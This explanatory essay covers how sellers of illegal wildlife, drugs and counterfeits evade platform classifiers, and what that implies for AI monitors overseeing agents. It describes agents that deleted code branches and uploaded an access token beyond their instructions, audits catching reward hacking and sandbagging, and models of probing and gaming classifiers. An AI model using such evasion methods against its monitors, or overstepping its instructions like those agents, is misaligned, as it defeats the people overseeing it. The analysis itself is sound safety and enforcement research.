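# How sellers of illegal goods adapt to automated detection, and what this implies for AI monitors

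## Automated enforcement, its error rates, and AI monitors

Automated enforcement is the use of software to find material that breaks an online platform's rules and act on it, usually by removing it. Marketplaces and social networks depend on it because their users post far more than any staff could read. They use it partly to find trade in goods that the law bans or restricts, such as protected animals and their parts, drugs, firearms and counterfeit branded products. The main tool is the enforcement classifier, a program that scores listings, posts or accounts on how likely they are to break the rules, so that the platform can block them, remove them or send them to a person for review.

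Sellers of illegal wildlife mostly use ordinary e-commerce sites, social media and messaging services, according to *Monitoring online illegal wildlife trade* (2024), a review by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC). The 33 studies in the review found 103,491 suspicious adverts for endangered species. Sellers of illegal goods were changing their wording to evade Facebook well before it used machine learning to detect them. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) recounts that the company used to filter hundreds of terms associated with drug sales and consult experts about new street names, and started using AI to find drug and firearm sales only in the summer of 2018.

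### The enforcement loop

When a seller posts a listing, a classifier scores it using its words, its pictures and the account's history. The platform flags listings that score above a set threshold, and the rest go up or stay up without further attention. The platform decides separately what to do with flagged listings. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether content breaks a given rule, and a different system then chooses whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). The reviewers' verdicts help train the next version of the classifier.

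*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written by staff at the travel site Booking.com, describes how an anti-fraud department works. Payment fraud is a different crime from selling ivory, but the detection systems are much alike. The anti-fraud system combines a trained model with hand-written rules. When investigators notice an attack that the model misses, they write a rule to cover the gap until retraining closes it, though the rule may soon stop working. Large e-commerce companies have the computing power to retrain their models every day.

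Sellers also learn from enforcement, because they can see whether a listing is removed or stays up. Tax and colleagues expect a blocked fraudster to keep "modifying their attack until successful", and they add that fraudsters sometimes retry an old method to check whether it still fails. This takes little planning and no knowledge of how the classifier works. Fraudsters do more of what got through and less of what failed, so undetected methods make up a growing share of what remains. This selection pressure exists whether or not anyone intends to evade detection, because the platform removes the behaviour it detects and leaves the rest.

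### Error rates, precision and the base rate

A classifier's false negative rate is the share of violating items it fails to flag, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent items it flags. Moving the threshold for flagging lowers one rate but raises the other. Meta gives the example of a banned image that someone has screenshotted and posted again. Technology that is too lax treats the screenshot as something new, while technology that is too aggressive removes millions of harmless posts.

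Neither rate tells a reviewer how likely it is that the flagged listing on the screen is really illegal. That number is the precision, the share of flagged items that truly violate the rules. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that truly violate them. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of violating items that the classifier catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

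precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000,000 listings, of which 1,000 are illegal (a base rate of 0.1%). Its classifier catches 95% of the illegal listings and has a false positive rate of 1%. It therefore correctly flags 950 illegal listings and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 legal ones, so its precision, the share of flagged listings that are illegal, is about 8.7%. If sellers adapt until the classifier catches only 60% of illegal listings, and nothing else changes, correct flags fall to 600 and precision falls to about 5.7%.

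| | Before sellers adapt (95% caught) | After sellers adapt (60% caught) |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal listings flagged | 950 | 600 |
| Illegal listings missed | 50 | 400 |
| Innocent listings flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Total flags | 10,940 | 10,590 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 5.7% |

Misses have gone up eightfold, while total flags have gone down by only 3.2%. An analyst watching the daily alert count could easily mistake that drop for noise. If the false positive rate also rose from 1% to 1.035% over the same period, the count would not change.

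*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of only 1 in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms would be correct. With a detection rate of 70%, that share would fall to 58%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would fall to about 2%, a level at which Axelsson expected the security officer to stop responding. Axelsson was concerned with wasted attention, but the same insensitivity to the detection rate also means that a seller's success in evading detection does not show up in the alert count.

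Real platforms publish much higher precision than 8.7%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Those figures cover many kinds of rule-breaking and describe only the content Meta acted on, which need not include everything a classifier flagged. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff sample actioned content and label it again. The sample therefore cannot include violations that were missed. If reviewers in the worked example judged every flag correctly before removing anything, the precision of removals would be 100% whether there were 50 misses or 400.

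### Drift, evasion and displacement

A classifier's error rate is measured on a particular set of items, and it can go out of date as the items the classifier receives change over time. This change is called drift. Ordinary drift has causes unrelated to detection, such as Christmas shopping, a pandemic or a redesigned listing form. Adversarial drift occurs when people or systems change their behaviour in response to detection. Tax and colleagues describe a case that falls between the two. When a company improves its login check, a different population of fraudsters reaches the payment check, so the payment model's data shift even though that model has not changed.

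Retraining a detector on recent data will usually deal with a redesigned form, but sellers respond to retraining by adapting again. It would therefore help to know which kind of drift is under way, though this is hard to tell from the data. Changes to a site tend to arrive suddenly and changes in fraud gradually, but companies often release site changes to a fraction of users first, so these can look gradual too. Tools that look for unusual items are prone to false alarms, since every new release on the site produces a burst of unusual but innocent behaviour.

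The problem is worse when the relationship between a listing's measurable features, *X*, and whether it is illegal, *y*, changes but the distribution of the features does not (P(*y* | *X*) changes and P(*X*) stays the same). Until someone supplies labels, the platform can observe only the distribution of *X*, so it cannot detect the change. A seller who makes an illegal listing resemble the thousands of legal ones around it comes close to causing this.

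Sellers may also adapt by moving the forbidden activity to another account, platform or channel. This is displacement, whereas evasion means continuing the activity in the same place in a form the classifier misses. GI-TOC describes a possible case of large-scale displacement in the wildlife trade. During the 2000s and 2010s, governments, particularly in Asia, put pressure on physical markets, and some of the trade may have moved online, where enforcement was weaker. GI-TOC calls the evidence for this anecdotal.

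Evasion and displacement can produce identical figures for a platform. The fall in confirmed illegal listings from 950 to 600 could be evasion, with all 1,000 illegal listings still on the platform and the false negative rate up from 5% to 40%. It could also be displacement, with 368 listings moved to a rival site and the classifier still catching 95% of the remaining 632. The platform would then have fewer illegal listings, even if the trade as a whole had not shrunk. To find out which has happened, someone has to count the illegal listings that the classifier did not flag.

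### Why missed items are hard to count

In the department that Tax and colleagues describe, fraud labels come from investigators, who take minutes or days over a case, and from outside notices, such as those of credit card issuers, which take days or weeks to arrive. Fraud that gets past both has no label. When the system blocks a transaction, the company can only suspect that it was fraudulent. Payment fraud at least has victims who complain, whereas someone who buys a protected parrot is a willing customer with little reason to report the sale.

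Companies can get unbiased labels by exempting a fixed percentage of transactions from blocking and recording which ones turn out to be fraudulent. Tax and colleagues say that many e-commerce companies use such control groups. This means knowingly letting some fraud succeed, which is harder to defend for sales of illegal pills than for hotel bookings.

Random sampling avoids that problem. Facebook (2019) estimates "prevalence" by having staff label a random sample of the content that people view, which picks up violations that nobody had detected or reported. However, because the sample is drawn from views, a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be included than a post seen once. This makes sense for viral content, but a listing seen by a few dozen interested buyers adds very little to the estimate.

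The low base rate also limits what reviewers can learn by sampling all listings evenly. Before the sellers adapt, the 989,060 unflagged listings in the worked example contain 50 illegal ones, about 1 in 19,800. Reviewers who labelled a random 10,000 of them would expect to find one or none. After the sellers adapt, a sample of the same size would contain about four, which is weak evidence that the classifier has stopped working.

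Reassuring detection figures can leave out missed violations. Meta's *How technology detects violations* states that for most kinds of violation, the company's technology finds more than 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it. This percentage excludes violations that Meta never acted on. In the worked example, if users reported one in ten missed listings, the equivalent figure would be 99.5% before the sellers adapted and 93.8% after, even though the share of illegal listings caught by the classifier fell from 95% to 60%.

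New tools occasionally find violations that earlier enforcement missed. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), one recent system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught. Nobody knows how many others remain. GI-TOC's count of wildlife adverts is also a minimum, because the studies behind it covered only some platforms, regions and species.

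### AI monitors

AI developers now use similar automated detection on their own systems. An AI monitor is a classifier or language model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or reasoning and flags harmful behaviour. The monitored systems are often agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become common to have one language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the working text a model produces as it reasons), or both. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), such monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers use inside their own companies. *Technical primer* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) explains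 that a flag can trigger an automated safeguard or a human review.

Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has a monitor of this sort. In its "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks each of the agent's tool calls, such as a command to delete a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic has extended this to most subscribers. Anthropic aims to stop incidents like those in its internal log, in which one agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

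AI monitors' error rates behave like those of marketplace detection systems. In Anthropic's tests, summarised by gu-log (2026), the first stage of the classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real "overeager" actions. The full pipeline reduced false positives to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate. If one tool call in 10,000 were overeager, only about 2% of the full pipeline's flags would be correct, even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

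*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) found the same trade-off when language models audited agent logs that human reviewers had already labelled: catching more misbehaviour meant more false alarms. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding one's abilities). The paper concluded that the auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case.

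Hall and Thompson could calculate a miss rate because people had labelled the logs beforehand, but a monitor in daily use has no such labels to check it against. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, and that it raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest severity. It also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is good evidence about the misbehaviour employees noticed, but little evidence about any that both they and the monitor missed.

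The agents in Anthropic's log were overeager and took initiative that the user had not intended, but they were not evasive. An ivory dealer, by contrast, knows that the platform forbids the sale and loses money whenever the classifier works. Platforms have run classifiers against such sellers for years. Can we use the platforms' record to predict how AI monitors will fare against AI systems that have reason to avoid detection?

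## Models of how a seller responds to a classifier

Since at least 2004, long before Facebook used AI to find drug sales, computer scientists have modelled the contest between classifiers and the people who try to evade them. Their usual test case was email spam. They treat detection as a game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other chooses how to disguise the content it is meant to detect. We can compare the models' predictions with what sellers of illegal goods did.

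### A seller's payoff

A simple version needs only four numbers. Let *v* be the value of a sale, *r* the share of buyers who still find the listing, *p* the chance that the platform catches it before it sells, and *k* the cost of posting it. On average the seller earns

payoff = *v* · *r* · (1 − *p*) − *k*.

For example, a sale might be worth 100 and a listing might cost 12 to post. A plain listing reaches every buyer (*r* = 1), but the classifier catches 90% of plain listings (*p* = 0.9), so the seller loses 2 on average. A disguised listing reaches only 60% of buyers (*r* = 0.6), but the classifier catches only 30% of disguised listings (*p* = 0.3), so the seller earns an average of 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 − 12 = 30. If retraining raises the catch rate for disguised listings to 90%, the average payoff falls to −6, and the seller gives up or moves elsewhere.

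A listing becomes unprofitable when the catch rate exceeds 1 − *k*/(*vr*), which is 88% for the plain listing and 80% for the disguised one. The disguised listing has a lower threshold because the disguise puts off some buyers, which reduces profit. A lower posting cost raises the threshold. If *k* were 2, a classifier would have to catch about 97% of disguised listings to make them unprofitable.

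The seller may leave well before that point. If a rival site offers a payoff of 10 per listing, it becomes the better choice once the first platform catches more than 63% of disguised listings. If the seller also loses an account worth 100 each time a listing is caught, the disguised listing's payoff drops from 30 to zero even if detection does not improve. For a seller who runs a website, the cost of a new domain after a seizure lowers the payoff in the same way.

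### A spammer who pays for each change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), the first of the main formal models, centres on the same trade-off. It sets a spam filter against a spammer who loses something with every feature of a message he alters. The filter is naive Bayes, a common type that scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is too high. The spammer looks for the set of changes that brings the total below the threshold with the least loss, and makes them only if he gains more than that by getting through.

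The filter's designer can anticipate this. For each innocent-looking message, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages whose easiest disguise would have produced that text. It therefore assigns a higher spam probability to messages that look the way disguised spam should look.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the improved filter missed 93. When the spammer could instead replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one 164. In the word-adding test, false positives also fell from two to none, since a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate if spammers always disguise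 theirs.

The near-complete recovery in the word-adding test depends on assumptions that favor the filter. The filter knew the exact penalties the spammer faced for changing a message, and the spammer assumed he faced an ordinary filter that made no allowance for his changes. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding game, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The spammer added innocent words until the retrained filter treated them as signs of spam, then dropped them. Once those words were gone from spam, the next retraining made the filter treat them as innocent again. A platform that retrains only on its latest data could fall into the same cycle, which is a reason to keep some old examples.

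### Learning about a classifier by testing it

Few sellers know how a platform's classifier works. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, therefore considered an adversary who can only submit items and see whether the classifier flags them. They counted how many such queries the adversary needs to find an unflagged item that is close to the cheapest possible. The cost of an item *x* is

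*a*(*x*) = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* |*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup>*|,

where *x<sup>a</sup>* is the item the adversary would ideally send (the best sales pitch, say), *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup>* are the values of feature *i* in the two items, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the cost of changing that feature by one unit.

They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and compare the total with a threshold. For features that vary continuously, they proved that an adversary can get as close as he likes to the smallest change that evades the classifier, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For yes-or-no features that all count equally, he can find an item that evades it with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He can do this without fully understanding the classifier. Even deciding whether a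 given yes-or-no feature ever affects the outcome is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

Lowd and Meek then tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on how many words the adversary considered. More than half of the disguised messages used within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and the worst used 50% more. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search could not start because the adversary never found a single change that altered the verdict.

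A spammer with a free test account can send thousands of queries without paying for them. A seller who pays 12 for each posting would spend 108,000 on 9,000 of them, which is the revenue from 1,080 sales. This suggests that platforms can slow sellers down by making feedback more expensive, for example by suspending accounts after a few flags. But the query counts are a poor guide to how much protection this would give, because Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and expected that knowledge of the domain would reduce the counts considerably. Marketplace sellers can also watch for free which of their competitors' listings survive. Lowd and Meek left open how much an adversary could learn by observation alone.

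### When the classifier moves first

A platform has to put its classifier into use before sellers can respond to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it and responds. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied this model to spam and compared it with two alternatives. One assumes that the adversary wants to do the filter as much harm as possible, which they considered too pessimistic because a fraudster wants profit and does not care about the filter's error rate as such. The other assumes that both sides move at once, which fails if the adversary can probe the filter first.

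The filters were trained on old email and tested on later email in chronological order, so the tests captured real changes in spam. One version of the Stackelberg filter significantly beat a standard classifier in 69 comparisons and lost in 6. Against a filter based on simultaneous moves, it won 16 and lost 14, so most of the benefit seems to come from expecting spammers to respond at all. On a corpus that covered only a short period, where spam had little time to change, the game-based filters gained hardly anything.

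Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave this kind of game the form that most later work uses. They call the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant responds with

Δ(*x*) = argmax<sub>*y* ∈ *X*</sub> [*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)].

Here *x* is the contestant's true set of features, *X* is the set of all possible feature sets, and *y* is any member of *X* that the contestant might present instead. The classifier's output *f*(*y*) is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing *x* into *y*. "Argmax" means the *y* that makes the bracket as large as possible, and this is the best response, Δ(*x*). Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected contestant changes only if some *y* that would be accepted costs less than 2. For a seller, *x* is a plain description of the goods, *y* is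 the listing as posted, and the cost includes losing buyers who are put off by the disguise.

Jury, the player who sets the classifier, often does best by setting the threshold above the score that makes someone qualified. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with scores from 1 to 100, in which anyone with 50 or more is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and each extra point costs a third. If the threshold is 50, unqualified people with 48 or 49 will raise their scores to 50 and be accepted. If it is 52, even someone with 49 would gain nothing by doing this, because the three extra points cost as much as acceptance is worth. Every decision is then correct, but qualified people with 50 or 51 have to raise their scores to be accepted. On a marketplace, the equivalent might be a dealer in legal antiques who has to supply extra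 paperwork because ivory sellers have learned to write like antique dealers.

### Cheap and costly features

A classifier should therefore rely on features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues open with the example of the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school until parents learn that the classifier uses it and buy books that no one reads.

They tested the idea on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places, half of which were spam. They assumed that web links and phone numbers were hard for spammers to give up, since removing them loses customers, and that the number of words was easy to change. Their classifier beat a standard one even with only a little gaming and with partly wrong assumptions about how hard features were to change. That is encouraging, because no platform knows exactly how hard each change is for sellers.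 But the gaming was simulated, and the real spammers in the data never had a chance to respond to the classifier.

At the lowest cost of alteration that Brückner and Scheffer tried, their fitted model predicted that senders would add or delete about 32 words per spam message. At 256 times that cost, it predicted fewer than two.

Sellers of illegal goods can usually change their wording easily, but an old account with good reviews is hard to replace. They also can't easily leave out a way for buyers to contact and pay them, or some sign of what is for sale, since buyers have to recognise it.

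### Secrecy and randomness

Platforms seldom publish their classifiers, presumably because sellers would study them. But Hardt and colleagues wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from a classifier's decisions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) models people who update their beliefs about a hidden classifier as they see more of its decisions. If those decisions are enough to identify the classifier, its accuracy should move towards what it would have been if everyone had known it from the start, so secrecy would only delay the effects of disclosure.

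Keeping a classifier secret can backfire. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error that a classifier makes when it is secret, and gives a condition under which this price is positive. When a classifier is public, its designer can predict how people will respond and train for it, but people's responses are harder to predict when they are guessing how it works.

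*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who see only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them. In the worst case, keeping the current classifier secret multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight people give to older classifiers. With *γ* = 0.9, the factor is about ten. But the model assumes that the decision-maker learns the true answer after every decision, and a marketplace rarely learns that it has missed an illegal listing. The result is a reason not to rely on secrecy, but it only weakly supports publishing a wildlife classifier.

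A compromise is to reveal a range of possible classifiers without saying which one is in use. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) finds that an intermediate amount of ambiguity works best. People in its model change their features only if the change would satisfy every classifier in the range, which can make gaming not worth the effort. Hikri and Rosenfeld note that this assumption suits people who want to be sure of acceptance, rather than those willing to rely on favourable odds. A student applying for one university place may want to be sure. The seller in the payoff example expects to lose three disguised listings in ten and still makes money, so this ambiguity would probably deter him much less.

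Randomness can also discourage disguise. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, half the population is unqualified and has a score of 1, and the other half is qualified and has a score of 2. Moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. Any fixed rule is right only half the time, because if it accepts only those with a 2, everyone with a 1 moves up. Suppose instead that Jury accepts everyone with a 2 and tosses a coin for those with a 1. Moving up now raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.5, which the cost cancels out, so nobody moves and 75% of decisions are correct. The other 25% are unqualified people whom the coin toss accepts.

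This scheme admits half of the unqualified people. A marketplace that copied it would leave up half of its plainly illegal listings so that sellers had no reason to disguise them, which would be very hard to defend. Jury also has a motive to break its promise, because once everyone shows their true score, it would do better to reject all the 1s. Braverman and Garg proved that, in their model, Jury has this motive whenever a random classifier is more accurate than the best fixed one.

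Random inspections are a more acceptable use of chance, but they have to be frequent. Suppose reviewers check a random share of unflagged listings before anyone can buy, and always recognise illegal goods. To raise the catch rate for disguised listings from 30% to the break-even point of 80%, they would have to check 71% of unflagged listings.

### How fast the platform retrains

In practice a disguise works until the platform retrains its classifier, but all these results treat it as either working or not. Suppose a new disguise costs 300 to devise and each listing that uses it earns 30 until retraining makes it worthless, so the seller breaks even after ten listings. A seller who posts once a day will profit if retraining takes a month and lose money if it takes a week. A ring posting at that rate from each of 50 accounts recovers the cost within a day.

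Speed therefore matters most against small sellers. It depends on the whole loop of labeling and retraining, since daily retraining does not help against a new disguise until somebody labels an example of it. Lowd and Meek ended by asking whether the knowledge needed to defeat a classifier today would be useful tomorrow. Their model can't be used to answer that question because its classifier never changes.

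Retraining cannot help when attackers have learned so much about a classifier's training data that they can imitate innocent items perfectly, a case Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) discuss in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*. No classifier that uses the same features can then tell the imitations from the innocent items, so people have to find new features, which is slow work. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that it can be worth making a classifier slightly easier to evade if the evasion then leaves traces that the defender can detect and learn from. This makes sense for a platform that expects some evasion anyway and mainly needs to know when it has happened.

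### Objections and later models

The original models assume that the designer knows what each change costs the seller. A marketplace doesn't know these costs, which vary between sellers. Someone with many throwaway accounts has much less to lose than a shop with years of good reviews. Hikri and Rosenfeld list later models that relax this assumption, including some in which the designer learns the costs over time and others in which they differ from person to person. Features that are costly to change are still safer in these models, but precise recommendations, such as how far to raise a threshold, depend heavily on the costs.

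The formula also assumes that every seller finds the best disguise immediately. Shao and colleagues cite later work on people who respond with errors, improve step by step, or plan ahead and accept a loss now for a gain later. The fraudsters Tax and colleagues describe seem to improve step by step. Selection pressure would push such sellers roughly where the formula predicts, but more slowly and with many failures. A platform might see its classifier's performance decline gradually rather than suddenly, as the formula predicts it would. Sellers who plan ahead are more worrying, because they could behave well for months to build up an account's reputation.

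Another weakness is that the models have a single adversary or treat many as one. Brückner and Scheffer combine all senders of email, honest and dishonest, into one "amalgamated" player. Real sellers compete, copy each other, and enter and leave the market. The models also leave out the option of moving to another site. In Hardt and colleagues' game, a contestant who would lose more by changing than he would gain from being accepted stays as he is and is rejected. The formula can therefore predict evasion but not displacement. Adding a rival site to the payoff example took one extra number, but a platform would have great difficulty measuring it.

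Finally, in these models the true label is fixed and eventually known. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the first training set is free of tampering, which is doubtful for a marketplace where sellers were disguising their listings before the classifier was introduced. The true label can also change. If a trader responds to enforcement by replacing ivory with legal bone, a classifier that accepts his new listings is correct. Some later work on strategic classification distinguishes this kind of real improvement from gaming the classifier.

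Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, drop the true label altogether, on the grounds that posts on social media often have none. In their model a user has something to say, *x*, but would gain attention by shifting it towards a harmful trend. The user publishes the version *z* that maximises

𝟙[*f*(*z*) ≤ 0] · *z*<sup>⊤</sup>*e* − *c*‖*z* − *x*‖².

The first factor is 1 if the filter's harm score *f*(*z*) is low enough for the post to stay up and 0 otherwise. The vector *e* is the direction of the trend, so *z*<sup>⊤</sup>*e* measures how closely the post follows it. The last term is a penalty for departing from the original message, and *c* sets how steeply it rises.

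Without a filter, the user would publish *x* + *e*/(2*c*). If the filter would block that, a user whose original message was acceptable moves to the nearest point on the filter's boundary, so posts cluster at the edge of what the filter allows. Ahmadi and colleagues regard this as a success because those users stay closer to what they originally meant, and they recommend setting the threshold where there is a lot of content nearby. A lower threshold restrains more people but also removes more speech. Finding the best balance is NP-hard even for linear filters.

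Their conclusion does not apply to contraband. A post that tones down an exaggeration to satisfy a filter may be a better post, but an ivory carving is just as illegal when its description follows the rules. If listings for illegal goods cluster just below a platform's threshold, sellers have most likely found out roughly where it is.

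## How sellers disguise wildlife, drugs and counterfeits in their listings

If sellers respond to classifiers as the models predict, they should change what is easy to change in a listing, such as its wording, and keep what attracts buyers. Researchers and journalists have read large numbers of real listings for wildlife, drugs and counterfeits, and most of what they found fits that prediction. It is much harder to show that the sellers were reacting to detection.

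### Ivory on eBay

eBay has banned ivory since 2009. A filter for the word "ivory" is a poor way to enforce the ban, because the word is also the name of a colour and sellers can choose other words. Alfino and Roberts (2018), in *Code word usage in the online ivory trade*, searched eBay's British, French, Italian and Spanish sites for 19 code words and phrases. They took the words from a 2014 list by the International Fund for Animal Welfare, a charity, and translated them from English. They ran each search once, in the antiques section, in January and February 2017.

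The searches returned 15,152 adverts. Alfino and Roberts checked the photographs for Schreger lines, a cross-hatched pattern specific to elephant ivory, and found 183 ivory items from 113 sellers. A filter that removed every match would have taken down roughly 80 other adverts for each piece of ivory. Alfino and Roberts identify the code words only by letters, to avoid compromising enforcement.

Six of the 19 words accounted for nearly 80% of the finds. Alfino and Roberts ranked the words by how much ivory each one led to, and the order was similar from country to country, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.88 (identical orders would give 1). They had not expected this across four languages, and suggested that trading conventions spread beyond individual markets.

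The correlations are weaker evidence of a shared code than they look. If a search for a word returned more than 5,000 adverts, Alfino and Roberts checked only the first 100 and left the word out of the ranking. This excluded the two words whose searches had found the most ivory. For the other 12 words, the table in their accepted manuscript shows only four finds in Spain. Some items also appeared on more than one national site, which raises the correlations even if no seller copied another's vocabulary. The two excluded words are better evidence of a shared code, because searches for each found ivory in all four countries.

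The method could find only sellers who used words that enforcers already knew. It would miss, for example, a term that only Italian dealers use, or an advert that names the wrong material. Miller reports in *Elephant ivory continues to be disguised and sold on eBay* that researchers have studied this kind of mislabelling in netsuke (small Japanese carvings).

### Live animals on Facebook

In *How Wildlife Traffickers Are Using Coded Language to Sell Protected Animals*, Postma (2026) identified nine Facebook groups in Indonesia with more than 70,000 members between them. Postma works for Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources. Members of eight of the groups used a code for prices but hid little else. One group was titled as a forum for selling animals, and its members posted more than 200 adverts in a single week, 18 of them for vulnerable species. Three of the groups had been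 on Facebook for at least five years, although Meta prohibits animal sales there.

Smith, Fiennes and Heys (2025), in *Investigating the illegal online trade of Indonesian parrots (Psittacine)*, analysed 283 posts from 38 Indonesian Facebook groups between January 2020 and August 2021, and found that sellers were already using the same type of price code. The sellers usually left the price out of the post and gave it in the comments or by private message. They often deleted a post once someone showed interest. Yet their photographs openly showed birds in trapping cages, paper bags and plastic tubes.

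Smith and colleagues concluded from the photographs that the traders did not fear Facebook or the police. But sellers would also behave this way if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that Facebook checked their words but not their pictures.

Many wildlife sellers don't disguise their listings. *Wildlife in Peril*, a fact sheet from ACCO, a group that campaigns against online crime, cites a 2020 study in which 58% of the Facebook pages and groups examined had "sale", "sell" or "buy" in the title. *Wildlife Product Trading in Online Social Networks* (Mou, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports that a filter for the word "ivory" caught every labelled sales post in its Twitter dataset. However, the researchers started from nine known ivory adverts, so they may have gathered mostly plainly worded ones.

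### Drugs in the comments under videos

Drug sellers often advertise on one platform and sell on another. Zha, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Cross-Platform Referral Traffic for Illicit Drug Promotion*, collected about 12.5 million comments from some 32,000 drug-related videos on YouTube and TikTok. They trained a language model to pick out "referral" comments, which recommend a seller and say where to find them. They found 154,753 of these comments, posted by 6,122 advertising accounts on behalf of 3,253 seller accounts. About 80% of the seller accounts were on Instagram, and most of the rest were on messaging apps.

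Zha and colleagues concluded that advertisers use busy platforms to reach people and then send them to platforms with looser moderation. Their data show the referrals clearly, but they did not compare how quickly the platforms remove drug sellers. Sellers also have a simpler reason to send buyers from a comment thread to Instagram, which is easier to sell on because it offers a page for photographs and a private inbox.

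The advertisers disguised their comments in several ways. About 69% of their comments contained slang and 22% contained drug-related emoji. Advertisers had replaced letters with similar-looking characters in 19% of the comments that Zha and colleagues checked for this. Fewer than 2% were images containing the seller's name. Of the advertising accounts, 31% had a seller's contact details in their username, so their comments only had to direct readers to it. Advertisers also staged conversations in which one account posed as a curious customer and another replied with a recommendation. Zha and colleagues found 6,018 such exchanges.

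Zha and colleagues tested a simple word filter, which looked for known drug names, slang, emoji and sales phrases, on 9,000 comments that people had labelled. It caught 102 of the 106 referrals (96%) but also flagged 537 innocent comments, so only 16% of the comments it flagged were referrals. The trained model caught 99% of referrals, and 95% of the comments it flagged were referrals.

So slang did little to hide these comments from anyone with a good glossary. It mainly made them hard to tell apart from comments by ordinary people who use the same slang to talk about drugs. The trained model performed much better because it could use the whole comment, and because Zha and colleagues had first restored the altered letters automatically. Neither test covers disguises that fooled the human labellers, who would have marked those comments as innocent.

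Of the 1,132 referral comments that Zha and colleagues began tracking on 13 December 2023, 886 were still online on 28 January 2024, a survival rate (the share of known violating items still online after a given time) of 78%. Zha and colleagues attributed this to evasion, but some comments may have survived because the platform didn't act on violations it could see. It had closed 281 of the advertising accounts for breaking its rules but left their drug comments in place.

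Official accounts describe similar tactics but give no figures. In a public warning quoted in 9to5Mac's *Illegal drug deals are proliferating over social media*, the US Drug Enforcement Administration says dealers advertise in "stories" that disappear after 24 hours, or in posts they quickly take down. The agency says they use code words and emoji to evade the police and the platforms' algorithms, and often move to an encrypted messaging app once a buyer responds. A researcher who collects posts once a week would miss many of these adverts, so studies of listings probably undercount short-lived ones.

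### Counterfeits behind generic listings

The brand name and logo that make a counterfeit handbag valuable are also what a marketplace's software looks for. *Hidden Links* (2026), a report by the United Nations crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), describes how sellers avoid detection by listing what seems to be a legitimate, unbranded product and sending buyers a counterfeit. Buyers know what they will get because, for example, an influencer on social media or a member of a closed online group has told them.

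The marketplace's software then has nothing to match, because the photograph and description are both of a generic bag, and there may be thousands of honest listings just like it. UNICRI notes that the marketplace often can't directly see the channels where sellers make the real offer.

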